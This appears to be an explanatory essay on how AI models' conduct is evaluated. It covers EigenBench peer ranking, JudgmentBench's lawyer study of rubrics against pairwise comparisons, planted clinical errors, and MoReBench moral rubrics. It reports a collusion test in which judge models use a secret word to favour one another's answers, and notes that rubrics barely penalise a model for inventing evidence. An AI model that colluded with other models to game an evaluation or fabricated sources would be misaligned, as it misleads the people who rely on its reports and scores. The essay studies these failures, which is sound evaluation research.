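Suppose the lists have two entries, which roughly correspond to warmth and frankness. A model with the disposition (2, 1) has a strength of 2 for a judge with the lens (1, 0), who looks only at warmth, and 1 for a judge with the lens (0, 1), who looks only at frankness. In practice the entries have no labels, so the researchers have to interpret them. When they had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge kindness while playing each of 20 historical figures, the lenses lay roughly along a line from secular figures such as Lenin and Richard Feynman to religious ones such as Pope Francis.

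Lenses represent differences in how judges read the same constitution, which a single set of strengths cannot show. For any one judge, though, uᵢ·vⱼ is still a single number per model, so that judge's fitted preferences are always transitive and cannot contain cycles.

The last step combines the judges. From the fitted model, Chang and colleagues calculate Tᵢⱼ, the probability that judge i would choose model j's answer as the best of the whole group. They then use EigenTrust, an algorithm for rating members of peer-to-peer networks, to find scores t that satisfy

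tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢTᵢⱼ

Each model's score is an average of the judges' ratings of it, weighted by the judges' own scores. Because the weights depend on the scores, the algorithm can start with equal weights, compute the scores, use those as the new weights and repeat until the scores stop changing. Here is an invented example with three models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 as judge | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
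| Model 2 as judge | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Model 3 as judge | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| EigenTrust score | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

Model 3 favours its own answers and the others don't, so its judgments get less weight and its score falls from 0.27 to 0.20. EigenBench reports scores on an Elo-like scale, 1500 + 400 log₁₀(Ntⱼ), where N is the number of models. A model with an average share scores 1500, so at least one model will always score 1500 or more, however badly the whole group behaves.

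### What EigenBench found

Chang and colleagues ranked eight 2025 models on constitutions for universal kindness, conservatism and deep ecology, using around 30,000 comparisons over 1,000 scenarios for each constitution. On kindness, the scores ran from 1435 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1551 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' self-ratings predicted these results poorly. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness and came sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest marks of the eight and came third.

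The researchers also gave each of five models five personas, including a Taoist assistant and a corporate one, and ranked all 25 combinations on kindness. The persona prompt explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model 21%, so a developer's system prompt may matter more to a product's kindness than the choice of model. The researchers conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts, which seems fair. But the split depends on which personas they chose, and more extreme ones would probably have raised the persona's share. That share also includes all the variance that the models' averages don't explain, including any that arises because a persona changes one model more than another.

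The choice of scenarios also affects the ranking. In a group of five models, Grok 4 scored 1468 for kindness on the AskReddit questions but 1559 on prompts that volunteers had written for an AI assistant, which moved it from fourth place to second. Rewording the constitution had much less effect. When five models each wrote their own version of the conservatism constitution from the same ten principles, the standard deviation of each model's scores across the versions was at most 16 points.

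It is easier to check whether EigenBench detects a deliberate difference between models. On a constitution about being loving, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1426, the lowest in a group of six. A version that other researchers had trained on that constitution scored 1573, and a version with the constitution in its prompt scored 1579.

To provide a human comparison, seven people, some of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the eight models' answers on kindness, giving about 400 verdicts each. Chang and colleagues calculated how each judge, human or model, would divide trust among the eight models, then added up the differences between two judges to get the distance between them. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. They conclude that models approximate human judgement about as closely as people approximate each other.

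The average distance between people is too low because it includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those seven zeros it is about 0.366, which widens the models' advantage. But some of that advantage may be an artefact of noise. An estimate of a person's views from 400 verdicts is noisy, and the distance between two people includes the noise in both estimates, while the estimates for the models probably rest on several thousand verdicts each. Seven people are also too few to represent human opinion about kindness.

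In another check, fifteen models judged one another's answers to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking was 12 swaps of neighbouring models away from the ranking by actual accuracy, out of a possible 105 (Kendall's tau of 0.77). Models can evidently reach a useful consensus about which of them know more science. This is weaker evidence about values, because competent judges of a chemistry question tend to converge on the correct answer, while judges of kindness could agree perfectly just by sharing a taste for flattery.

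### Whether better-behaved models are better judges

EigenTrust gives more weight to models with higher scores, on the premise that a model that follows the constitution more closely is also a better judge of conduct. Chang and colleagues doubt this holds for every value. They think kind models are probably better at recognising kindness, but plainspoken models may be no better at recognising plain speaking. A person can also know what honesty requires and still lie, and a model could do the same.

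The most favourable evidence comes from general helpfulness. Liu and colleagues ranked 15 models by how good their answers were and again by how well they judged other models' answers, using GPT-4o as the reference judge for both. The rank correlation between the two was 0.74 on AlpacaEval and 0.79 on Arena-Hard, rising to 0.84 and 0.97 when the researchers discarded GPT-4o's contradictory judgments. The correlations were generally much lower when weaker models replaced GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o sets the standard for both rankings, a model whose preferences match GPT-4o's will do well on both, whether or not those preferences are good.

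Where answers are right or wrong, the link between answering well and judging well also appears across models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between the two kinds of accuracy on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern among 11 models, but the judges were much better at recognising correct answers than at catching wrong ones, so a judge could look skilled simply because most of the answers it judged were right. After allowing for this, they found only a weak link between answering a question correctly and judging someone else's answer to it correctly.

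That result counts less against EigenBench because EigenTrust weights whole models, and the link held across whole models. But none of these studies measured values. A direct test would have people judge a set of responses for kindness and check whether the models with the highest kindness scores agreed most often with those judgments. It would also compare EigenTrust's ranking with one that weighted every judge equally, a comparison Chang and colleagues do not report.

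The premise may not matter much for the eight models on the kindness constitution. The top and bottom scores were 116 points apart, which gave the highest-ranked judge a little less than twice the weight of the lowest, so equal weights would probably have produced a similar ranking. Weighting could matter more in a group with greater differences or with judges who collude. Chang and colleagues tested collusion by adding models told to put a secret word in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. The colluders' scores rose quickly as their number grew, but the honest models kept roughly the same scores relative to one another. The colluders did not always follow their instructions, and the researchers expect that more obedient ones would dominate the ranking once they were in the majority.

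## Which format detects real differences in quality

Rubric scores might rank Response B, which warns about withdrawal, above the flattering Response A, while pairwise comparisons rank A above B. Neither result can show that the other is wrong because, as Yang and colleagues point out, each format is its own definition of quality.

One way to test a format is to check how much graders agree when they use it. If the result changes with every grader, the format can't be measuring much. But graders can also agree because they share a bias, such as rewarding responses that look thorough.

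It would be better to check both formats against a fact about the responses that depends on neither. In mathematics, this can be the right answer. For a legal brief, it might be whether the client won, but that also depends on the facts, the law and the judge. Judging conduct by its outcome has the same problem. A user who follows Response A may feel well a year later, while a user who reads Response B may ignore it and relapse.

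Researchers can also create responses that differ in a known way and test which format detects the difference. Someone still has to decide whether the change made the response worse. Nobody would dispute that a hundredfold error in a dose does, but people might disagree about a loss of nuance.

### Legal documents at three levels of quality

*JudgmentBench* uses documents deliberately written to differ in quality. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks, with their expert-written rubrics, from a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three quality levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The instructions varied six qualities together across these levels: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance.

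The researchers deliberately kept the levels close so that comparing documents would not be trivial. When GPT-5.4 compared documents from neighbouring levels, it picked the excellent one over the good one 69% of the time, and the good one over the intermediate one 67% of the time.

The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, and the comparisons took less than half the time.

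| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the better document | 0.669 | 0.542 |

Both rows describe the same judgements. Comparisons look almost perfect and rubrics almost useless in the first row, but the second suggests that comparisons are only somewhat better than rubrics.

The win rate counts each judgement separately, with a tie in rubric scores counting as half. A lawyer comparing two documents favoured the better one about two times in three. The rank correlation first pools all the judgements on a task, using the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons and average scores for rubrics. Pooling cancels out random mistakes. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The lawyers'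 pooled comparisons ordered a pair of levels correctly on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the pair.

With only three levels to rank, the correlation also moves in large steps. Unless levels tie, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 on any one task, so swapping two neighbouring levels in an otherwise correct ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

Pooling lawyers' judgments helped rubric grading much less. Average rubric scores ordered two quality levels correctly on only 53% to 60% of tasks. If a rubric gives points for the wrong things, averaging more lawyers' scores only makes the wrong order more consistent. The lawyers' rubric scores agreed moderately when several of them graded the same document (a reliability of 0.442), so agreement among graders is weak evidence that their scores reflect quality.

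The more useful measure depends on the task. Pooling thousands of verdicts can give a reliable ranking of models, but a single verdict on one pair can be expected to be wrong about a third of the time, even when it comes from a practising lawyer.

Lawyers with 20 or more years in practice favoured the better document in 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance, or senior lawyers may not have fully shared the researchers' idea of excellence.

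### Why the rubrics missed the difference

Yang and colleagues looked at how individual criteria scored documents of different quality levels. On criteria that award points, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. When an excellent document was compared with an intermediate one, these criteria gave the excellent document more points only slightly more often (14.1% of the time) than they gave it fewer (10.5%).

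Total scores varied widely, so the rubrics were not too easy. Their criteria were also mostly relevant, since 67 of the 84 criteria in five rubrics that the researchers checked corresponded to one of the six qualities. But most of those 67 concerned completeness, and a shallow document can still mention every required point.

*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) objects that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. Nagl also argues that real answers differ in which issues they cover, a difference rubrics detect well, whereas these documents got better or worse in every respect at once. Yang and colleagues partly answer the second objection with 1,500 pairs of documents that were strong in some qualities and weak in others. GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons (58%) than with rubrics (45%), but no lawyers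 judged these documents.

Pairwise comparison is not always better. Nagl reviews a study by Cope and colleagues in which GPT-5 graded 205 student scripts from four American law exams. Giving it the professor's rubric brought its grades closer to the professor's, and comparing scripts in pairs with the rubric did not improve them further. The test probably favours the rubric, because the person who wrote it also gave the grades against which GPT-5 was measured.

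Yang and colleagues also tried eight models as graders, and all of them did better with comparisons. The table gives win rates for five of the models and for the lawyers.

| Grader | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.702 | 0.449 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.820 | 0.533 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.852 | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.465 |

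The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, so a program that only counted words would have beaten every grader in the table. Claude Opus 4.8's apparent large advantage over the lawyers in identifying the better document may therefore come from favoring longer documents.

With the rubric, GPT-5.4 did worse than chance because of the points it deducted. From intermediate to excellent documents, the average points it awarded rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but the average points it deducted also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the excellent documents had the lowest average total. Without the deductions, the share of tasks on which excellent documents outscored intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%. For the lawyers, it rose only from 57% to 63%.

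Longer documents probably gave GPT-5.4 more to penalise. Conduct rubrics also often rely on negative points, so their authors should check that a model grader isn't marking down careful answers because they are longer.

### Reversing the lengths

The better documents were nearly always longer, so Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent document unchanged and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one, longer than the excellent document by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the target for the new version was 2,000.

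The lawyers had preferred the excellent document 70.3% of the time, but now preferred it 43.7% of the time. They usually chose the longer document, even though it was written to instructions for weaker work.

To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers used a simple model in which L is the contribution of length and Q is the contribution of everything else:

p(before) = 0.5 + Q + L

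p(after) = 0.5 + Q − L

Half the drop gives L = 0.133, which leaves Q = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 0.203 advantage over chance. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 12 lawyers, and the confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

The model assumes that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed only length. The second assumption is doubtful, so the 66% is not a measure of bias. Asking for twice as many words can produce useful analysis as well as padding, and length can be part of the quality, since a memo that deals with more exceptions needs more room.

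Under the model, the lawyers would prefer the excellent document 57% of the time if length had no effect. This figure is not comparable to the rubrics' 54.2%, because all 300 pairs included an excellent document and the lawyers did not score the new versions with the rubrics. The rubrics may also reward length. Nobody knows how much of the advantage of comparisons over rubrics would remain if the documents were equally long.

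### From legal documents to conduct

Pooling judgments can help on any subject, but only if the average grader tends to choose the better response, as the lawyers did. People judging an assistant's conduct may not, given that users rate sycophantic answers more highly. Suppose users prefer Response B to the more flattering Response A only 45% of the time. The majority of 17 users would then choose B about 34% of the time, and the majority of 101 only about 16%. Collecting more comparisons would turn a mild preference for flattery into a confident ranking that puts the more flattering response first.

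The six qualities in *JudgmentBench* also tend to make a document longer, but good conduct sometimes means saying less. Response B is the shorter of the two antidepressant answers, so graders who shared the lawyers' preference for length would tend to prefer Response A.

The problem with the rubrics seems more likely to carry over to scoring normative quality. Legal experts wrote and reviewed the rubrics for particular tasks, and most criteria still failed to separate one level from another. Criteria for care or respect are harder to write than criteria for the contents of a closing checklist.

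On the other hand, much bad conduct is a definite act, such as inventing a source, and a single rubric criterion can catch it even when the rest of the response is charming. *JudgmentBench* varied the quality of the documents but did not plant specific wrongs in them, so it can't show which format is better at finding one.

### Planted errors in clinical answers

Farrow and colleagues, whose rubric scores missed a hundredfold dose error, planted specific errors in AI answers. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers, two other models identified which of 13 types of error could apply to each, and another model inserted one of those errors. The table shows how each benchmark's rubrics scored the original and altered answers.

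| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

Farrow and colleagues score each benchmark's rubrics by taking the share of pairs in which the original scored higher and adding half the share of ties. A perfect rubric would get 1, and one that could not tell the versions apart would get 0.5. HealthBench gets 0.599, LiveMedBench 0.544 and HealthBench Professional 0.516. The Professional rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench, so they are less likely to have one that covers the fact that changed.

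The tie rate also depends on the type of error:

| Planted error | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 23.6% | 64.1% | 85.8% |
| Wrong treatment | 34.0% | 56.9% | 81.1% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 38.7% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Too much urgency | 41.8% | 66.9% | 87.8% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 55.8% | 76.4% | 87.9% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 56.0% | 70.6% | 82.7% |
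| Invented evidence | 65.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 66.8% | 86.4% | 88.9% |
| Wrong dose | 68.5% | 84.6% | 92.7% |
| Overgeneralised finding | 69.7% | 83.1% | 90.4% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 71.9% | 80.3% | 90.9% |
| Overconfidence | 72.6% | 80.7% | 93.7% |

The remaining type, failing to ask for information, resulted in ties 70.3% of the time on LiveMedBench and was too rare to measure on the other two benchmarks.

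The rubrics were best at catching errors that their authors could foresee. A physician writing criteria for a question about chest pain will probably include one about urgent care, and an answer that tells the patient to wait will fail it. Few authors would think to add a criterion against a blood pressure target that is five points too high.

Several of the error types that rubrics rarely detected are failures of honesty. When the planted error was invented evidence, the original response scored higher under HealthBench's rubrics in 18.8% of pairs and the altered one scored higher in 15.6%, so a model could make up studies with little effect on its average score.

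Some of these errors may matter less to a patient. The clinicians who checked a sample disagreed most about whether four types of error, including invented evidence and overconfidence, could change the diagnosis or treatment. But they agreed strongly that wrong doses and thresholds could, and the rubrics were among the worst at catching those.

Farrow and colleagues added criteria for known types of error, and the criterion for invented evidence caught 90.6% of the inventions. It also often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after the grader's training data ended. As an alternative, they had a model search for evidence on each claim in 380 pairs with tied scores. The search flagged the planted error in about 78% of pairs, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. The researchers did not establish how many of those claims were wrong.

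A separate experiment used MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each come with one correct and one false answer. A model wrote detailed rubrics for these questions with access to the source of the correct answer, and 79% of the criteria checked specific facts. On the hardest questions, the rubrics scored 0.792 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Without the fact-checking criteria, they scored 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. These figures imply that the correct answer scored higher in about 77% of pairs with those criteria and 47% without them. The false answer didn't win more often without them, but the remaining criteria, on matters such as relevance and completeness, often didn't distinguish the two answers.

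Rubric grading can miss real errors as well as planted ones. Nagl describes a study by Karp and colleagues of a Polish exam for a public procurement appeals board. The exam committee failed three model-written judgments for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. A model grader gave the same judgments 85 to 90, even though it had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

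### Whether a comparison would have caught the errors

Farrow and colleagues do not report testing a pairwise grader. No published test seems to have had a pairwise grader compare a sound clinical answer with a copy containing a single planted error. *JudgmentBench* doesn't test this either, because its documents differed from each other throughout.

Two studies come close to testing this. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) pairs correct clinical notes with altered copies, but the models judge each note separately. A model gets credit only if it judges both notes in a pair correctly, so one that marks every note as wrong scores zero. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) asks models to tell original answers from copies containing false information, shown side by side. However, its questions were not clinical, and its graders included GPT-4o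 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. It also warns that two nearly identical answers rarely occur in practice. The planted error in such a pair stands out because everything else matches, a clue the grader doesn't have when two answers are written independently and differ in every sentence.

Some evidence suggests that comparisons may do better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that a model grader scoring responses separately from 0 to 100 used only about 20 different numbers, so 67% of pairs tied. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly, it nearly always chose a winner, and its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the real difference was small to 94.1% when it was large. The ties in that study came from coarse scoring, whereas the clinical ties came mostly from missing criteria. A comparison without a rubric could in principle break both kinds,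 since the grader can consider any difference between the responses.

Breaking a tie is useful only if the choice reflects a real difference in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini kept picking a winner between responses whose separate scores differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. On many of these questions, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. A pairwise grader might therefore break the clinical ties at random.

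To detect a real difference in quality, a judge has to understand the error. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), models compared correct formal proofs with flawed ones, and a choice counted only if it stayed the same when the proofs swapped places. RISE-Judge-7B, a model trained for judging, was right 96% of the time when it only had to recognise that a proof was in the wrong formal language, but never when an elaborate structure hid faulty reasoning.

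A capable pairwise grader would probably catch the hundredfold dose error. It might do worse than a rubric on invented evidence, because the altered answer appears better supported and a grader that can't look up the study may prefer it. Farrow and colleagues have already built the pairs needed to test both predictions. The test would involve running each pair through a pairwise grader in both orders, with ties allowed, and repeating the runs to separate real detection from guessing.

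### How much a rubric adds to each format

Other studies have tested both formats with and without written criteria. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings from 1 to 5 on how well model responses in 47 language varieties matched what a native speaker would write. Some ratings concerned tone, including whether a response was helpful and fair, which comes close to conduct. The study then tested how well eight models could reproduce the ratings when shown either one response at a time or two responses to the same prompt. When shown two, the models still gave each response its own score instead of picking a winner.

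A detailed rubric raised the models' macro-F1, averaged over the five possible ratings, by 4.3 points out of 100 when they were given one response and by about 1 point when they were given two. It also improved their predictions of which response people had rated higher, by 2.5 points with one response and about 1 point with two. All eight models had a higher macro-F1 with two responses and no rubric than with one response and the rubric. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 22.3 with one response and no rubric, 32.2 with one response and the rubric, and 37.4 with two responses and no rubric.

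This suggests that part of the benefit of comparison comes just from seeing another response. An evaluator may get that benefit while still giving absolute scores.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found much the same with web pages in *WebDevJudge*. The models judged 654 pairs of pages, each pair built to the same request. On average, their agreement with expert preferences was over 8 percentage points higher when they saw both pages together than when they graded each page separately. GPT-4.1's agreement rose from 60.9% to 70.3%, still well below the 84.6% that people reached. The models compared pages about as well with no criteria as with rating scales or a rubric, but they graded single pages much better with yes-or-no criteria than with five-point scales.

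A rubric helped people more than it helped the models, though mainly in deciding when two pages were equally good. Two experts comparing pages agreed 65% of the time without a rubric and 92% of the time with one, on a smaller sample. Excluding ties, their agreement rose only from 91.3% to 95.5%.

Both studies may overstate the advantage of seeing two responses. The human raters in *MENLO* saw both responses when they scored them, and the experts in *WebDevJudge* compared the two directly. Only the models that saw both responses were therefore doing the same task as the people whose judgments set the standard.

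Often there is only one response to judge, as when a developer reviews a past conversation. The grader then needs something other than a second response to set its scale. Whitehouse and colleagues showed the models three graded examples in addition to the rubric, which added about another 4 points of macro-F1 on average but hardly improved their predictions of which response people had rated higher.

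## Scoring conduct on which reasonable people disagree

A hundredfold dosing error is wrong whatever the reader's values, but many questions about conduct have no single right answer. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to tell her dying father that the family business has failed. A frank answer advises her to tell him because he has a right to know, while a protective answer advises her to let him go on believing the business is sound because the truth can only hurt him now. Thoughtful people could prefer either, and no further fact about the two answers would settle which is better.

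An evaluator who scores answers on which reasonable people disagree must take a side or find a way to avoid it. Rubric grading and pairwise comparison differ in who takes the side and whether anyone can tell afterwards.

### The argument for written criteria

People who favour rubrics for this kind of conduct can argue that when an assistant advises millions of people, those people should be able to inspect the values it acts on. A rubric sets out those values as written criteria, with points to show how much each one counts, so anyone who disagrees can identify the line they object to and propose another.

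For example, a critic who cares more about personal choice could propose different points for the antidepressant rubric's four criteria.

| Criterion | Original points | Critic's points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about stopping abruptly | +5 | +2 | Not met | Met |
| Respects the user's right to decide | +3 | +7 | Met | Not met |
| Asks about the prescriber | +2 | +1 | Not met | Met |
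| Endorses the decision without qualification | −4 | −1 | Met | Not met |
| Score with the original points | | | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Score with the critic's points | | | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The ranking reverses even though the critic accepts every criterion and verdict. The two sides can now argue about whether the user's right to decide should count for more than a warning. They could not have identified this dispute from a vote for Response A over Response B.

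Each step of the argument has a weak point. Evaluators have a reason to keep criteria secret, since developers can train a model on published ones. Criteria state values only in part, because graders have to interpret phrases such as "respects the user's right to decide", and nobody writes down their interpretations. And seeing a criterion doesn't give anyone the power to change it. For example, a patient who thinks HealthBench's physicians are too cautious can read their rubrics but has no say in them.

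Two more fundamental objections are that criteria may build in their writers' moral views while looking neutral, and that a response may earn points for mentioning considerations when the hard part is weighing them. Both objections are easier to assess with real rubrics for moral dilemmas.

### MoReBench

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to write such rubrics without taking sides. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, of whom 64% had doctorates and the rest had a lower degree and relevant professional experience. About 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 74% were men. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 for each. In about 59% of the dilemmas, a person wants advice, for example on whether to eat a friend's unappealing cooking to spare their feelings. In the rest, an AI system has to act on its own,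 for example by deciding whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

Each criterion has a nonzero weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Nearly half have a weight of +2, and fewer than one in ten have a negative weight. The experts also sorted the criteria by subject. About 39% concern identifying the relevant considerations, 24% how the response integrates them, 16% whether it helps someone to act, 13% clarity, and 8% whether it avoids harmful or illegal advice.

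The instructions were to write criteria that most good responses would meet, whatever their line of argument, and that did not depend on any moral theory. A second expert then revised each rubric and was told to remove criteria that assumed controversial claims, defined as claims that a substantial portion of moral philosophers disagree with. A criterion could therefore stay in if it assumed a claim that most philosophers accept, even if most of the public rejected that claim.

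The researchers also left some hard decisions to individual experts, such as whether a parent should tolerate the other parent's occasional punishment of their child to keep the marriage peaceful. They encouraged reviewers to consider that punishment might prevent a greater harm to the child, but a reviewer who thought it always wrong could write that into the rubric.

The scoring is equivalent to the min-normalised formula, so a response also earns points for each negative criterion it avoids, such as 3 points for avoiding one weighted −3. Read literally, the equation printed in the paper would raise a response's score for meeting a negative criterion, but the paper's text describes the reverse. So does *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), a critique of the benchmark.

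The grader is GPT-oss-120b, which Chiu and colleagues chose for its low cost. On 100 dilemmas, its verdicts had a macro-F1 of 77.2 out of 100 against an expert's, and the experts' verdicts had 74.9 against each other's. The researchers also report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.75 between experts, which they call excellent. But a macro-F1 of 74.9 normally goes with a chance-corrected figure of about 0.5, so the experts may have agreed only moderately.

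Chiu and colleagues mainly graded the models' thinking, which is the reasoning they write before answering. The scores of 14 models ranged from 36.1 to 70.3 out of 100, and larger models were not consistently better. The researchers also report scores corrected for length. On average, the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 47.9% of those about integrating considerations. The harm-avoidance figure is probably high partly because a response can satisfy a negative criterion by never raising the subject.

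### Good arguments for opposite conclusions

If the rubrics are neutral, a good argument should score equally well whichever conclusion it supports. Chiu and colleagues tested this on 30 dilemmas, using arguments of about 500 words. Six experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality for a conclusion chosen at random, and five other experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusion. Scores differed significantly between the three levels of quality. The two sets of high-quality arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.56).

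This is encouraging, but it can't rule out bias in individual rubrics, because the random choice of conclusions would hide it. Suppose every rubric favoured one conclusion, giving 0.69 to a good argument for it and 0.39 to a good argument against it. Each set would contain about half of the favoured conclusions, so both would average about 0.54. Detecting this bias would require comparing the scores for opposing conclusions within each dilemma, with several arguments on each side so that differences between writers averaged out.

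The difference between quality levels is also less impressive than it looks, because the instructions for a high-quality argument were to cover the relevant considerations and the people affected thoroughly, which is much of what earns points under the rubrics.

### Listing considerations and weighing them

A single rubric makes the objection about listing easier to assess. In one dilemma, a climbing team in the Himalayas can finish its medical research only by continuing with Alex, who has early signs of altitude sickness. The rubric has 20 criteria whose weights total 51, including 6 for two negative criteria.

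A response could mention every consideration on this list and state a conclusion, but never weigh the competing values, justify the conclusion or check it against the values it has named. It would lose 8 points for those three omissions and score 43/51, or 0.84.

Suppose an experienced climber replies that the research matters, but confusion at that altitude can kill, so the team should turn back. This reply plausibly meets the criteria, worth 3 points each, for describing the dilemma, weighing two values, naming the main risk, stating a conclusion and justifying it. It also avoids both negative criteria. Its score is 21/51, or 0.41. Among other points, it misses 2 for identifying Alex as the strongest climber and 2 for considering the team's grant funding.

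A defender could reply that someone facing a hard decision benefits from seeing all the considerations, including ones they would reject. That is a fair point about advice, but less so about judgement. The experts could also have written more criteria about weighing considerations, but a grader can much more easily mark yes or no on whether a response compares two values than on whether it compares them well.

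The same rubric supports the objection that criteria build in their authors' views. It deducts 3 points for claiming that one option is universally correct. Someone who believes that nobody may ever risk a companion's life for research would lose those points by saying so. Many philosophers would endorse the caution behind this criterion, but that caution is still a substantive view about how confident people should be.

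### Giving models the experts' task

Zhu and Lazar argue that *MoReBench* makes models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. An open answer follows one line of thought, so a model may omit a point it is aware of. They therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done. GPT-oss-120b then judged whether each human criterion matched the underlying point of something in the model's rubric. The table gives the weighted share of the human criteria that each model's rubric captured, and the score of its open answers under the human rubrics.

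| Model | Human criteria captured (%) | Score of open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The last four models are small and old, and their rubrics captured nearly as many human criteria as those of the first three. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. It could also mean that the test is easy, since a long list of general points offers many chances to match a criterion. A useful control would measure how many human criteria a rubric for an unrelated dilemma captures by accident.

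They also looked for criteria that only one side had written, using 100 dilemmas chosen because the experts' rubrics seemed to contain the most unique points. Across 11 models, they counted 5,748 criteria that only the model had and 2,542 that only the experts had, a ratio of 2.26. The models wrote somewhat longer rubrics (about 27 criteria per dilemma against the experts' 23, in another sample), but that explains only a small part of the difference. GPT-5.4 helped decide which criteria were unique, and its own rubrics had the highest ratio, 4.44, and were also the longest of the 11.

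The experts and GPT-5.4 included different considerations in their rubrics. In one dilemma, a journalist named Alex must decide whether to write a tribute to a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the experts' rubric included the points that another journalist might write the piece anyway and that the other band members might be blameless. It left out two points that GPT-5.4's rubric included, that Alex's lifelong love of the band could be a source of bias and that Alex could consult an editor.

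Across all the dilemmas in this comparison, the models' extra criteria were mostly about practical wisdom and framing, while the experts' were more often about particular consequences. The models' criteria included taking concrete steps, presenting the dilemma in a balanced way and connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Having models write the rubrics would therefore save time but also change the standard, and would probably raise the scores of balanced, procedural answers.

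### Rewriting the human criteria

Zhu and Lazar then examined the wording of the experts' criteria. They found 5,181 pairs of criteria, one from an expert and one from a model, that made the same or nearly the same point about a dilemma, and graded the same responses on both versions. The responses met the expert's version 81.4% of the time and the model's 89.4%.

The experts' criteria were often stricter than the model's. In a dilemma about taking a German shepherd to college, the expert's criterion required a response that "honestly assesses" whether a small dorm room was suitable and humane for a large, active dog. The model's criterion required only that the response consider the dog's welfare and whether the setting suited it. GPT-5.4's answer met the model's criterion but not the expert's.

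The experts had been told to write criteria that most good responses would meet. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the 500 public rubrics against that rule and rewrite any that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the changes. In all, 44% of the criteria were rewritten. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points.

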